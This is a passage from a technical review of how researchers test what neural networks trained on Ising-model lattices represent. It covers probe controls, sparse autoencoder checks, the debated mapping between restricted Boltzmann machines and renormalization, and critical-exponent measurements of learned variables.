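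Control tasks don't carry over directly to lattices, because large lattices almost never repeat the way words do. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the targets among the samples and reports 1 − (probe error / error on shuffled targets). This score can detect a probe that has memorized its training samples, but not one that has learned to calculate the energy itself, because such a probe works on new lattices and fails on shuffled targets, just like a probe that reads the energy from the network.

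Fitting the same probe to the raw spins does expose it. For linear probes, one can work out the result in advance. With no external field, flipping every spin leaves a lattice's probability and energy unchanged but reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its spins. A linear probe on the raw spins therefore scores 0 for the energy, 0 for the absolute magnetization |M| and 1 for the magnetization M. This makes it trivial to read M out of a first layer, but a linear probe can read out the energy only if the network includes a non-linear step before the probed layer's output.

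### Random features in untrained networks

Training isn't needed to supply that step. Suppose a unit adds the spins of two horizontal neighbours and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It outputs 2 when both spins are up and 0 otherwise. A second unit with the opposite weights outputs 2 when both are down. A convolutional network applies each unit at every position, and many such networks then average the results. On a lattice whose opposite edges join, the two averages add up to 1 + p, where p is the average product of horizontal neighbours, and they differ by twice the magnetization per spin. Two more units do the same for vertical neighbours, which gives the rest of the energy.

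Random weights would produce other mixtures of the same quantities, and a linear probe can almost always recover each quantity exactly. An untrained convolutional layer with four filters can therefore give R² = 1 for both relevant operators of the Ising model.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that the problem is general. A weighted sum of enough random non-linear units can approximate almost any smooth function of their input. They passed two hidden variables through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network. With random weights, the probe's R² was close to 1 once the network was about 100 units wide, so it no longer distinguished the untrained network from a trained one. At a width of 1,024, the reverse fit did distinguish them, giving about 0.2 for random weights, 0.78 after training, and 0.99 after training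 with a penalty on large weights.

They found a similar pattern in DINOv3, a large image network, using drawn scenes with 12 known positions of people and animals. The probe's R² was 0.88 for the trained network and 0.33 for an untrained copy, but tuning the probe's penalty on large weights raised the untrained figure to 0.66. A badly fitted baseline can therefore make training look more important than it is. The reverse fit, which predicts activations from positions, gave an R² of 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained copy.

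The reverse fit isn't always reliable either. On two other image sets, untrained networks scored higher than trained ones because the untrained networks' activations varied in only a few directions, so a few factors could account for most of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore compare each score with the highest score possible given that network's activations.

Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty. They learn, without labels, to break activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. A second language model described each feature and was then scored on how well it could identify where the feature was active.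 In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, though the gap was wider for the smallest ones. The features did differ in deeper layers, where those in trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few.

Some measurements do separate trained from untrained networks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports feature scores of 0.801 for a trained Qwen model and 0.608 for a randomly initialized one, with similar gaps for two other models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, where sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained networks than random ones. They suggest text is unusual because its meaningful units, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input. An untrained network's score depends on the data, the architecture and the measure, so each experiment needs its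 own untrained baseline.

### Energy that passes for magnetization

A probe can also pick up a variable that merely moves together with the one it is supposed to measure. Ising data sampled over many temperatures are a clear case. On a very large lattice, random fluctuations are negligible and the exact solution gives these values per spin, with J = 1:

| Temperature | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 3.0 |
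|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | −1.95 | −1.88 | −1.75 | −1.46 | −1.11 | −0.93 | −0.82 |
| Absolute magnetization | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network trained to estimate temperature computes only the energy, which is all it needs. With equal numbers of samples at these seven temperatures, a linear probe for |M| would still reach R² = 0.95, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the order parameter.

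Sampling at a single temperature removes the shared trend, but this is enough to separate E from |M| only above T_c. At any fixed temperature, their covariance equals T² times the rate at which the average |M| changes with temperature. Well above T_c this rate is small. At T = 3, E and |M| share roughly an eighth of their variance on a lattice 16 spins wide and less than 1 per cent on one 64 wide. At T = 2 they share about three quarters at any lattice size, because most fluctuations in a cold lattice are isolated flipped spins, each of which raises E by 8 and lowers |M| by 2. At T_c the shared fraction shrinks only logarithmically with the lattice's width.

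At any temperature, one can test whether a network computes the energy or |M| by holding one nearly constant, provided that the other still varies. A 4×4 lattice with joined edges has 424 configurations with energy −16. |M| is 12 in 176 of them, 10 in 192 and 8 in 48. The remaining 8 consist of two stripes of opposite spin and have no magnetization. A network that computes only the energy treats all 424 alike, so a probe for |M| scores 0. On larger lattices, one can pool samples from several temperatures and keep those whose energy falls within a narrow band. To test for the energy, one can instead keep samples within a narrow band of |M|.

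*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models. Its probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead the model to the right answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might simply detect position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position removes the link between state and success but keeps the effect of position. The real probes beat those trained on shuffled labels by 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1.

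Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, broke the correlation in the training data instead. They trained networks to label 16×16 Ising lattices as ordered or disordered, and included ordered lattices with unusually low magnetization, which the energy classifies correctly but the magnetization does not. Every unit in the final layer then followed the energy almost perfectly, with the same or opposite sign. This makes it clear what these networks learned, but Manning-Coe and colleagues changed the task by choosing data that favoured the energy. Keeping such lattices for testing would help show what ordinary training produces.

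### Variables that are present but unused

The pair of convolutional units described above also shows how a network can carry a variable it never uses. Suppose the next layer adds the two averages to obtain the energy. Their difference, which is proportional to the magnetization, is still in the activations, and a probe will read it perfectly. Yet deleting the direction of the difference does not change the output, while deleting the direction of the sum makes the output the same for every lattice.

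Trained networks also keep information they don't need. In one version of the grid walk, obstacles leave only up and down as possible next steps at three positions, and the probabilities of each step are the same at all three. The transformers had to predict only the next step, yet an early layer represented the three positions differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* attributes this to architecture, since attention, the operation that combines information from earlier steps, computes the position with little computation even when the task doesn't require it.

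Interventions also need safeguards. One common test swaps part of a network's activations between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that when any invertible non-linear map could be used to choose which part to swap, the test succeeded almost perfectly even on randomly initialized networks. A map that flexible can itself produce the match, just as an overly powerful probe can. Restricting the map to linear functions prevents this but misses variables with a curved code. An intervention on a lattice network should also be compared with interventions on random directions of similar variance, because deleting any high-variance direction may disrupt the output.

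### Variables that nobody looked for

A probe tests only for the variable that the experimenter chose. Morishita and Todo (2021), in *Randomized-gauge test for machine learning of Ising model order parameter*, trained networks on an Ising model disguised by, in effect, flipping the same randomly chosen set of sites in every sample. The order parameter becomes a sum in which those sites count negatively, and the ordinary magnetization stays near zero in both phases. The networks extracted the disguised order parameter or the energy, as they do with the ordinary model. A probe for the ordinary magnetization alone would have missed the disguised order parameter.

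The reverse fit measures how much of the network's representation the variables fail to explain. In the DINOv3 experiment, the 12 positions left about four fifths of the variance unexplained, so most of what the network represented was something else or a nonlinear function of those positions.

Sparse autoencoders have performed poorly on data with a known answer, so they may not be a good way to search the remainder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some active much more often than others. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all the most frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. On real language models, autoencoders with some of their parts frozen at random values scored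 close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

### A minimum set of controls

A claim that a network represents the energy or the magnetization should survive at least these five checks:

| Control | How to apply it to Ising data | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Probe several random initializations of the same architecture, tuning the probe each time | Random features |
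| Surrogate data | Train the same network on lattices with shuffled spins, then probe it on real lattices | Scores that don't depend on learned spatial structure |
| Raw input | Fit the same probe to the spins | A probe that computes the variable itself |
| Held-out temperatures and sizes | Fit the probe on some and test it on others | Correlated stand-ins and overfitting |
| Intervention | Delete or shift the direction, and compare with random directions | Variables that the network doesn't use |

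Shuffling the spins within a lattice preserves its magnetization exactly but destroys its spatial pattern, so the product of two neighbouring spins falls, on average, to about the square of the magnetization per spin. If a probe reads the energy of real lattices as well from a network trained on shuffled lattices as from one trained on real lattices, its score on the second network is no evidence that training taught that network about neighbours.

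Testing a probe at held-out temperatures works because two variables rarely keep the same relation everywhere. A straight line fitted to the three coldest columns of the table above predicts |M| from the energy very well there, but at T = 3 it gives 0.57 instead of 0. Changing the lattice size is another check, because above T_c doubling the width roughly halves the average |M| per spin but hardly changes the energy per spin. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) similarly fits a probe to the odd-numbered months and tests it on the even ones. Kutluozen and colleagues fitted probes on one drawing style and tested them on another. The average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy, so the trained network still did better.

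Probes that pass such checks can provide strong evidence. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer's activations would contain the belief states of the process it was trained on, which in one case form a fractal. They found the fractal with a linear probe, and it emerged gradually during training, which neither random features nor an overly powerful probe would explain. The probe still worked when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest, and its output collapsed to a single point when they shuffled the belief states. They also tested the most obvious alternative, that the activations represent only next-symbol probabilities. For a process in which different belief states can imply the same next-symbol probabilities, distances between activations matched distances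 between belief states (R² = 0.95) better than distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

Probing a network throughout training also shows when a variable becomes available. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) describes transformers that learned an artificial grammar in stages, using longer stretches of context at each stage. Each hidden variable became linearly readable at the stage that required it. The architecture and the type of probe stayed the same throughout, so the change must have come from what the network had learned.

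## Whether the layers of a trained network carry out renormalization

Finding a variable in one layer shows little about how the network computed it from the layer below. The strongest early claim about neural networks and RG was that each layer computes its variables by coarse-graining the layer below, so a stack of layers repeats the RG step.

The claim that a trained network's layers carry out renormalization can mean three things. The rule that turns one layer's values into the next could be a coarse-graining rule, such as Kadanoff's majority vote (the same map). The couplings that describe each layer's values could change from layer to layer as the renormalization group (RG) predicts (the same flow). Or the layers could drop short-range detail and keep what matters at a distance (the same information discarded). One can hold without the others. For example, if a layer's units take independent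 random values regardless of the input, the coupling between them is zero. RG also takes a high-temperature lattice towards zero coupling, so the flow would match even though the layer keeps no information about the input.

### The Mehta-Schwab mapping

*An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) made the claim for stacks of RBMs, in which the hidden spins of one RBM supply the data for the next. An RBM gives each combination of visible spins v and hidden spins h an energy E(v,h) and a probability proportional to e^(−E).

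On the physics side, Mehta and Schwab used a scheme of Kadanoff's. Let U(v) be the energy of a lattice divided by its temperature. The scheme links the lattice to a smaller set of coarse spins h through an adjustable function R(v,h), and summing over the original spins gives the coarse spins their own energy U′:

e^(−U′(h)) = Σ_v e^(R(v,h) − U(v)).

The step is exact if Σ_h e^(R(v,h)) = 1 for every v, in which case e^R is the probability of h given v. Physicists usually can't meet this condition, so they choose R to make the free energy of the coarse system (minus the logarithm of its summed weights) as close as possible to that of the original.

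The mapping itself is one line:

R(v,h) = U(v) − E(v,h).

Substituting this into the formula for U′ cancels U(v) and leaves Σ_v e^(−E), which is proportional to the RBM's distribution over its hidden units. The hidden units therefore correspond to the coarse spins. The step is exact when the RBM reproduces the data distribution exactly.

As an illustration, Mehta and Schwab built a network by hand, without training, that decimates the one-dimensional chain. They set the weights at each layer to the couplings that the renormalization group gives. Half of the visible spins are not connected to the hidden layer, which they call an important shortcoming.

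### What the mapping leaves open

The mapping doesn't determine which weights training will produce, and matching the free energies doesn't constrain them. Under the mapping, the free energy of the coarse system is minus the logarithm of the RBM's partition function, Σ e^(−E). Adding a constant to E changes the free energy but not the probabilities, so an RBM with random weights can have exactly the right free energy.

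The exactness condition is stronger because it has to hold for every lattice separately, but it doesn't guarantee coarse-graining either. For example, an RBM can have one hidden unit for each pair of neighbouring sites a and b, connected to both with weight w. Summing over that unit gives 2 cosh(w(a+b)), the same expression as in the decimation of the chain, and it acts as a coupling K with e^(2K) = cosh 2w. With w ≈ 0.76, this RBM reproduces the critical Ising model perfectly. Under the mapping, this counts as an exact transformation, even though the RBM has 3,200 hidden units for the 1,600 spins of a 40×40 lattice with joined edges. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2020), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, constructed other examples that satisfy Mehta and Schwab's equations without performing an RG flow. They conclude that the argument only shows some aspects of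 RBM learning to be consistent with the structure of RG.

The way networks are trained makes them differ further from renormalization. RBM training is meant to reduce the divergence between the model and the data, whereas Kadanoff's scheme reduces a difference in free energy, and Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that these are distinct approximations. De Mello Koch and colleagues note that contrastive divergence doesn't follow the gradient of any function. Most current networks differ even more, because gradient descent adjusts all their layers together to reduce a single loss, and they have no energy E(v,h) to put into the mapping.

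Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick disputed the resemblance between learning and RG in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2017), while Schwab and Mehta defended it. Li and Wang still called the discussion "not totally uncontroversial" in *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018). In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow* (2018), Iso, Shiba and Yokoo relate the criticism of the mapping to the question of what makes a feature relevant. Physicists keep the long wavelengths because they want to know about large-scale behaviour, but someone interested in short wavelengths would keep those instead. An RBM is not told which features to keep, so one could argue that only labelled data can determine which are relevant. Schwab and Mehta agree that the task decides what is relevant when there are labels, but their claim is about training without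 them. Iso and colleagues take the middle position that an RBM extracts some kind of feature without labels and that experiments can find out which kind.

The evidence on this point favours the critics. In Koch-Janusz and Ringel's dimer experiment, an RBM with few hidden units learned to represent pairs of noisy spins, which any RG step would have discarded.

Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*, claim to prove that training is equivalent to RG for the one-dimensional chain. They define a coupling between the network's outputs and show that it tends to zero during training, just as RG drives the chain's coupling to zero. But the proof assumes that the best weights are all zero, in which case every output is 1/2 whatever the input. Like the coin-flip layer, such a network reaches the same end point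 as RG but retains no information about its input. Their loss also counts all spin configurations equally, so training never involves the chain's actual coupling.

### Blocks in trained stacks

Mehta and Schwab also trained a stack on 40×40 Ising lattices at K = 0.408, about 8 per cent above the critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, the same reduction as with 2×2 blocks. The architecture did not encode which sites were neighbours, but after training each hidden unit coupled mainly to a compact patch of the lattice. The patches were similar in size within a layer and larger in each successive layer. The 25 top units were enough to reconstruct the large-scale appearance of individual lattices.

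This supports the same-map reading, but the evidence is only visual, since Mehta and Schwab didn't measure couplings or exponents for the trained stack. A simpler explanation for the patches is the L1 penalty used in training, which penalizes each weight in proportion to its size. Mehta and Schwab made it strong enough to rule out all-to-all connections. A unit limited to a few strong connections does best when they link it to spins that vary together. On an Ising lattice those are neighbours, so many compression methods with this penalty would probably produce patches.

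Taylor quantified the comparison using stacks of three RBMs, lattices 64 spins wide and a similar penalty. The blocks were about the size expected from block spins of width 2, but locality weakened with depth. Only about half of the second layer's units and a quarter of the third layer's responded to a local region of the original lattice.

Taylor then treated each layer's units as an Ising lattice and fitted the exponent ν, whose exact value is 1, from how the correlation length changed with temperature.

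| Layer | Block-spin RG | Trained RBM | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 1.174 | 1.178 |
| 2 | 0.969 | 0.729 | 1.452 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.0 | 1.933 |

The RBM's figure for the first layer looks tolerable, but the data fit the assumed curve poorly. By the third layer, the correlation lengths were close to zero. This counts against the same-flow reading, but the directly simulated lattices also gave values far from 1, so the fits are fragile. The hidden units of a fully connected RBM also have no positions of their own, so any correlation length between them depends on where the experimenter places them, and a poor layout could make a successful coarse-graining look disordered.

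Running the stack backwards avoids the second problem, because the output is an ordinary lattice. Taylor started from 8×8 Ising lattices and generated 64×64 ones. Correlations in the generated lattices were too strong at distances below 10 and too weak between 10 and 20, and ν was 0.763, compared with 0.973 for direct simulation. A stack that kept the long-range information and lost only short-range detail should have produced errors mainly at short distances.

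Li and Wang point out that even a network laid out like an RG calculation need not learn the same variables. They built one from small invertible blocks, some of which pass only one of their four outputs up to the next layer, and trained it on a continuous version of the critical 16×16 Ising model. Each of the four top-level variables responded to its own region of the lattice, much as a block spin would. But conventional RG applies one fixed rule repeatedly in search of a fixed point, while this network learns whatever sequence of rules turns the lattice into independent random noise.

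### The flow towards the critical temperature

Iso and colleagues looked for a flow of temperature in a single RBM. They fed it a lattice, sampled the hidden units, used these to generate a new lattice, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. The lattice keeps the same number of spins throughout, so this isn't coarse-graining in the usual sense. The training data were 10×10 lattices, 1,000 for each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They measured the temperature of the generated lattices with a second network, trained on examples to recognise it.

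With 64 hidden units, the measured temperature approached T_c in several rounds when the lattices started at T = 0 and in about 50 when they started at T = 6. Lattices that started at T = 2.25 stayed there. The result was the same when the training data left out the two temperatures nearest T_c, but it depended on the number of hidden units. With 225 hidden units, more than the 100 visible units, the temperature reached T_c after about ten rounds and then kept rising. RBMs trained only on hot lattices flowed to high temperature, and those trained only at T = 0 flowed to low temperature.

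Renormalization moves a lattice away from the critical temperature T_c, the opposite direction from the restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). Iso and colleagues recognised that the experiment contradicts the claim that the two produce the same flow, but they still saw a connection. A lattice at T_c contains clusters of every size, and they conjectured that it therefore combines the features of all temperatures and is stable when an RBM keeps adding those features.

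This explanation has a problem. Given enough rounds, repeated sampling produces lattices from the RBM's own distribution. If training had fully succeeded, that distribution would match the training mixture, and the thermometer would show a broad spread between 0 and 6. A single peak means that the RBM has failed to reproduce its data, so the peak needs an explanation in terms of that failure.

Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, found one. They first reproduced the flow on lattices 10 and 100 spins wide. Then they removed the information that was supposed to cause it:

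- They trained an RBM on data from the mean-field model, where each spin responds to the average of the others and has no particular neighbours. That model's critical temperature is 4, but the flow still went to about 2.27.
- They trained another only on perfectly ordered and completely random lattices, which contain no information about the shape of the lattice. The flow went to 2.27 again.
- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, redrawn at every step from a bell curve fitted to the trained values. The flow still approached 2.27.

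The lattices at the end of these flows had magnetizations of 0.65 and 0.35 per spin for the two original sizes and 0.55 for the mean-field data, yet the thermometer assigned all of them to the critical temperature. The exact formula for an infinite lattice shows why, since every magnetization above zero and up to 0.65 belongs to a temperature within 1 per cent of T_c. A thermometer that relies on magnetization will therefore classify a partly ordered pattern as critical, whether or not its spins have the right correlations. Any process that adds some disorder to ordered lattices and some order to random ones will appear to flow to T_c. Veiga and Vicente conclude that the thermometer had learned the geometry of the Ising model, while the RBM had learned only that there are two phases.

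The RBMs had learned something about neighbours. Iso and colleagues multiplied the weight matrix by its transpose, which shows roughly how strongly two visible sites influence each other through the hidden layer. In RBMs trained at a single temperature, this influence faded faster with distance when the training data came from a higher temperature, as real spin correlations do. On the larger lattices, Veiga and Vicente found some influence between neighbours after training on all temperatures and none after training on only the two extreme temperatures. Both RBMs flowed to T_c, so measuring the temperature could not distinguish them.

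### Correlations at different distances

De Mello Koch and colleagues measured how correlations fall off with distance instead of using the thermometer. Theory gives exact rates for this decay at the critical temperature, T_c. Their restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) had between 100 and 1,024 visible units. The patterns from repeated reconstruction agreed with the renormalization group (RG) at the largest scales but differed at short ones.

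This is the best evidence that RBMs and RG keep the same large-scale information. The disagreement at short distances isn't a serious objection by itself, because two valid blocking rules can also leave different short-range structure. But the agreement at large distances is less decisive than it seems, because the spin correlation of a critical lattice falls by only 16 per cent when the distance doubles, and lattices of this size allow only a few doublings. A partly magnetized pattern also has a nearly constant spin correlation at large distances. The energy correlation is a better test because it falls much faster.

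De Mello Koch and colleagues also compared a single RBM layer with a single RG step, using correlations between visible and hidden units. A block spin should correlate strongly with the spins in its own block and less with those further away, and the trained RBMs showed patterns of this kind. Unlike Mehta and Schwab's pictures of weights, these correlations can be compared numerically with an actual RG step. However, they found a further difference from RG when they examined how the temperature changes.

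### Relative entropy across layers

Erdmenger and colleagues measured how far the description has moved from the original after each step or layer. They used the relative entropy

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the original distribution and q is the one after coarse-graining, with a correction for the spins that are gone. It is zero if the two are identical. For the Ising chain at T = 2, their formula gives 0.099 per spin after one decimation and 0.111 after two. Further steps add almost nothing, because there are hardly any correlations left to lose.

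They then compared the input of a feedforward network with its deeper layers. The curve had the same shape, rising steadily to a plateau whose height depended on the statistics of the weights and biases. These networks had random weights, so the resemblance can't be evidence that training leads to RG. One would also expect such a curve from many processes that lose information step by step.

The relative entropy also showed no sign of the phase transition in the two-dimensional Ising model, changing smoothly as the coupling passed through its critical value. The random networks also have a critical point, which affects how deep a network one can train, and the relative entropy showed no sign of that either. It measures how much has changed but does not distinguish lost magnetization from lost short-range detail. The claim that networks and RG discard the same information depends on that distinction.

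## Measuring the critical exponents of learned variables

Critical exponents can show which quantities a coarse-graining fails to preserve. Each relevant operator has its own exponent, so a coarse-graining that distorts the magnetization should give the wrong magnetic exponent even if it preserves the energy.

### Monte Carlo RG step by step

Robert Swendsen's Monte Carlo RG, published in 1979, measures exponents from sampled configurations without calculating the couplings of the coarse lattice. Write the probability of a configuration as proportional to exp(Σ K_α S_α). Each S_α is a sum of products of spins, such as all neighbouring pairs or all groups of four around a square, and K_α is its coupling. The procedure has five steps:

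1. Sample many configurations at the critical temperature.
2. Coarse-grain each one with the map under test.
3. Compute every S_α on the original lattice and its counterpart S′_α on the coarse lattice.
4. Compute two tables of covariances: A, between each S′ and each S, and B, between each pair of S′.
5. Solve A = BT for the stability matrix T and find its eigenvalues.

The entries of T are the derivatives ∂K′_α/∂K_β, which measure how much each coarse coupling changes when one original coupling changes slightly. Covariances are enough to find them because a small increase in K_β changes the average of any quantity by that increase times the quantity's covariance with S_β. A is therefore the response of the coarse averages to the original couplings, and B is their response to the coarse couplings, so A = BT by the chain rule.

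The one-dimensional chain allows a check by hand. It has a single coupling K, so T is one number, the covariance of S′ and S divided by the variance of S′. For decimation, T is tanh 2K, which equals the derivative dK′/dK from the earlier rule tanh K′ = (tanh K)². At K = 0.5, T is 0.76, so a small change in K shrinks at the next step.

Flipping every spin leaves some of the terms unchanged (the even ones) and reverses the sign of the others (the odd ones). With no field, even and odd terms are uncorrelated, so researchers analyse them separately. Near the fixed point, the largest even eigenvalue is b^(y_t) and the largest odd one is b^(y_h), where b is the block width. For the two-dimensional Ising model with b = 2, the exact values are 2 and 2^(15/8) ≈ 3.67.

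The estimates depend on the number of coupling terms and samples. The first step is usually the least accurate because the original couplings are not yet at the fixed point. *Novel Approaches to Renormalization Group Transformations in the Continuum* (2020) adds that a finite lattice limits the number of steps.

### A learned coarse-graining

Chung and Kao (2019), in *Optimal Real-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations with Artificial Neural Networks*, replaced the majority rule with a map learned by an RBM. The RBM applies one 8×8 filter of weights at regular intervals across the lattice. If x is the weighted sum of the spins under the filter, the coarse spin is up with probability e^x/(e^x + e^(−x)). Infinite weights on a 2×2 block and zeros elsewhere would reproduce the majority rule.

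They trained the RBM by contrastive divergence on 10,000 critical configurations of a 32×32 lattice, then ran Monte Carlo RG on a million new ones. The table gives their estimates of y_t, whose exact value is 1. Figures in brackets are statistical errors in the last digits.

| Coupling terms | Learned map, step 1 | Majority rule, step 1 | Learned map, step 2 | Majority rule, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
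| 1 | 0.9217(9) | 0.904(1) | 0.9281(8) | 0.953(2) |
| 2 | 0.9910(8) | 0.966(2) | 0.9875(8) | 0.998(2) |
| 3 | 0.9971(9) | 0.968(2) | 0.9977(8) | 1.000(2) |
| 4 | 1.0004(9) | 0.968(2) | 1.0020(10) | 0.998(2) |
| 5 | 1.0005(10) | 0.968(3) | 1.0032(11) | 0.997(2) |
| 6 | 1.0009(10) | 0.968(3) | 1.0018(10) | 0.997(2) |
| 7 | 1.0001(11) | 0.967(3) | 1.0016(10) | 0.997(3) |

With all seven terms, the learned map gives the correct exponent after one step, while the majority rule's estimate is about 3 per cent too low. After the second step, the two estimates match. Training therefore produced a map whose estimates converge faster than the majority rule's, but to the same exponent.

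A longer study by Chung and Kao (2020), *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, varied the filter's width. At the first step, filters 2 and 4 sites wide did no better than the majority rule, while those 8 and 16 sites wide gave an estimate of 1.000. The 8-wide filter's first-step estimate was poor early in training and approached the exact value only after about 30 passes through the data.

The estimates were worse for the magnetic exponent, which has an exact value of 1.875 and belongs to the most relevant operator under RG. The learned 8-wide filter gave 1.8941 at the first step and 1.8827 at the second. The simple majority rule was closer at both steps, with 1.8804 and 1.8758.

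In three dimensions, the smallest filter gave the most accurate estimate of y_t, whose accepted value is about 1.587. After four steps, the filter 2 sites wide gave 1.587, and those 4 and 8 sites wide gave 1.558 and 1.551. The small filter's weights were nearly uniform, averaging about 0.53, so it was little more than a softened majority vote.

Ron, Brandt and Swendsen (2017), in *The surprising convergence of the Monte Carlo renormalization group*, had already obtained excellent results with such a vote and no learning. Their coarse spin follows the same probability formula, with x equal to w times the sum of the eight spins in a 2×2×2 block. They adjusted w until the leading eigenvalue stayed nearly constant from step to step. At w = 0.4314, y_t was 1.593 after one step and 1.591 after five, whereas under the majority rule it rose slowly from 1.42 to 1.58. They needed a different value,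 w = 0.555, for the magnetic exponent.

The correlations on the coarse lattices were still changing from one step to the next, so the couplings had not reached the fixed point even though the exponent had settled. The exponent can therefore be estimated accurately without locating the fixed point precisely.

Chung and Kao also connected their map to real-space mutual information (RSMI). On a 4×4 lattice, a learned 3×3 filter reached an RSMI of one bit, the maximum for a binary variable. But the filter leaves only seven sites for the environment, all next to the block, so the result can't show that the variable carries long-range information.

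This success is compatible with the RBM's failure on noisy dimers, because the Ising data contain no competing pattern and sharing one filter across the lattice forces every coarse spin to follow the same rule.

### A phase classifier used as a field

Chung and Kao trained their network with a standard objective, but they designed its architecture to turn one lattice of spins into a smaller one. Most networks don't output a smaller lattice. In *Adding machine learning within Hamiltonians*, Bachtis, Aarts and Lucini (2020) found a way to measure an exponent for an ordinary phase classifier.

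Their network has three fully connected layers and outputs a number f between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a lattice is ordered. The training lattices had K between 0.27 and 0.36 or between 0.52 and 0.61, so the network saw none near the critical value of 0.441. Bachtis and colleagues then treated the output as a physical quantity and added it to the energy:

E_Y = E − Y · V · f

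where V is the number of sites. The new field Y multiplies Vf just as a magnetic field multiplies the sum of all spins. Raising Y makes configurations that the network labels as ordered more probable.

Averages at nonzero Y can be computed without a new simulation by weighting configurations sampled at Y = 0 in proportion to e^(KVfY). The calculation uses the network's output but not the configuration's energy. On 64×64 lattices, a positive Y pushed the system towards the ordered phase and a negative Y towards the disordered one. A magnetic field, by contrast, aligns the spins whichever sign it has.

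To find the exponent, Bachtis and colleagues coarse-grained lattices with the majority rule and applied the network to the results. They compared these with original lattices of the same size. For each field Y, they looked for the field Y′ at which the original lattices gave the same average output as the coarse ones. The slope dY′/dY at Y = 0 plays the part of the eigenvalue, and the exponent is

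θ_Y = ln 2 / ln(dY′/dY).

The measured exponent for the classifier's output is 0.534(3). The same exponent is 1/y_h = 8/15 ≈ 0.533 for a magnetic field and 1/y_t = 1 for a field that couples only to the energy. The output therefore behaves like the magnetic operator.

This tests an ordinarily trained network more directly than a learned coarse-graining does. Nothing in the classifier's architecture or loss rewards it for summarizing blocks or predicting distant spins. Physicists already know that the coarse-graining rule works in two dimensions, so a wrong exponent would suggest that the classifier was the cause. The result wasn't guaranteed, because the classifier could have labeled the phase from the energy alone, and an output that followed the energy should have given an exponent near 1.

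Repeating the comparison with temperature in place of Y gave ν = 1.01(2) and a critical K of 0.44063(21), close to the exact value of 0.44069. These results are weaker evidence about the network because the comparison uses f only to match two sets of lattices by temperature, and many other quantities that change smoothly with temperature would also work.

The value of θ_Y does not identify the variable exactly either. A good classifier gives a lattice and its spin-flipped copy the same label, but the magnetization M changes sign between them, so the absolute magnetization |M| is a more likely candidate. On critical lattices, the typical sizes of M and |M| grow equally fast with the lattice's width, so fields coupled to them have the same exponent. A field coupled to any roughly linear function of |M| has that exponent too. The measurement also covers only the final output, so the hidden layers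 could compute the energy as well without affecting it.

### Networks that run coarse-graining backwards

Researchers can also use critical exponents to check lattices that a network has generated. In *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group*, Rançon, Rançon and colleagues (2025) trained networks to turn a coarse Ising lattice into a plausible fine one. The original fine lattice can't be recovered from a coarse one made by majority vote, so the aim is to produce the right distribution of fine lattices.

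The smallest network has three weights. It copies each coarse spin into a 2×2 block, then computes a weighted sum over the 3×3 neighbourhood of every site, with one weight for the centre, one for the four sides and one for the four corners. The sum determines the probability that the new spin is up, and the network draws each spin independently. Rançon and colleagues trained it on critical lattices paired with coarse versions made by majority rule. To generate a lattice 128 spins wide, they started from a single random spin and applied the network seven times.

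The exponents η and 1/ν, whose exact values are 0.25 and 1, were measured both from how fluctuations grow with lattice size and from the stability matrix after coarse-graining the generated lattices again.

| Lattices from | η, lattice size | η, stability matrix | 1/ν, lattice size | 1/ν, stability matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.251 | 0.248 | 1.020 | 0.973 |
| Network with 3 weights | 0.195 | 0.282 | 1.155 | 1.111 |
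| Network with 6 weights | 0.218 | 0.285 | 1.112 | 1.067 |
| Network with 10 weights | 0.222 | 0.287 | 1.096 | 1.055 |

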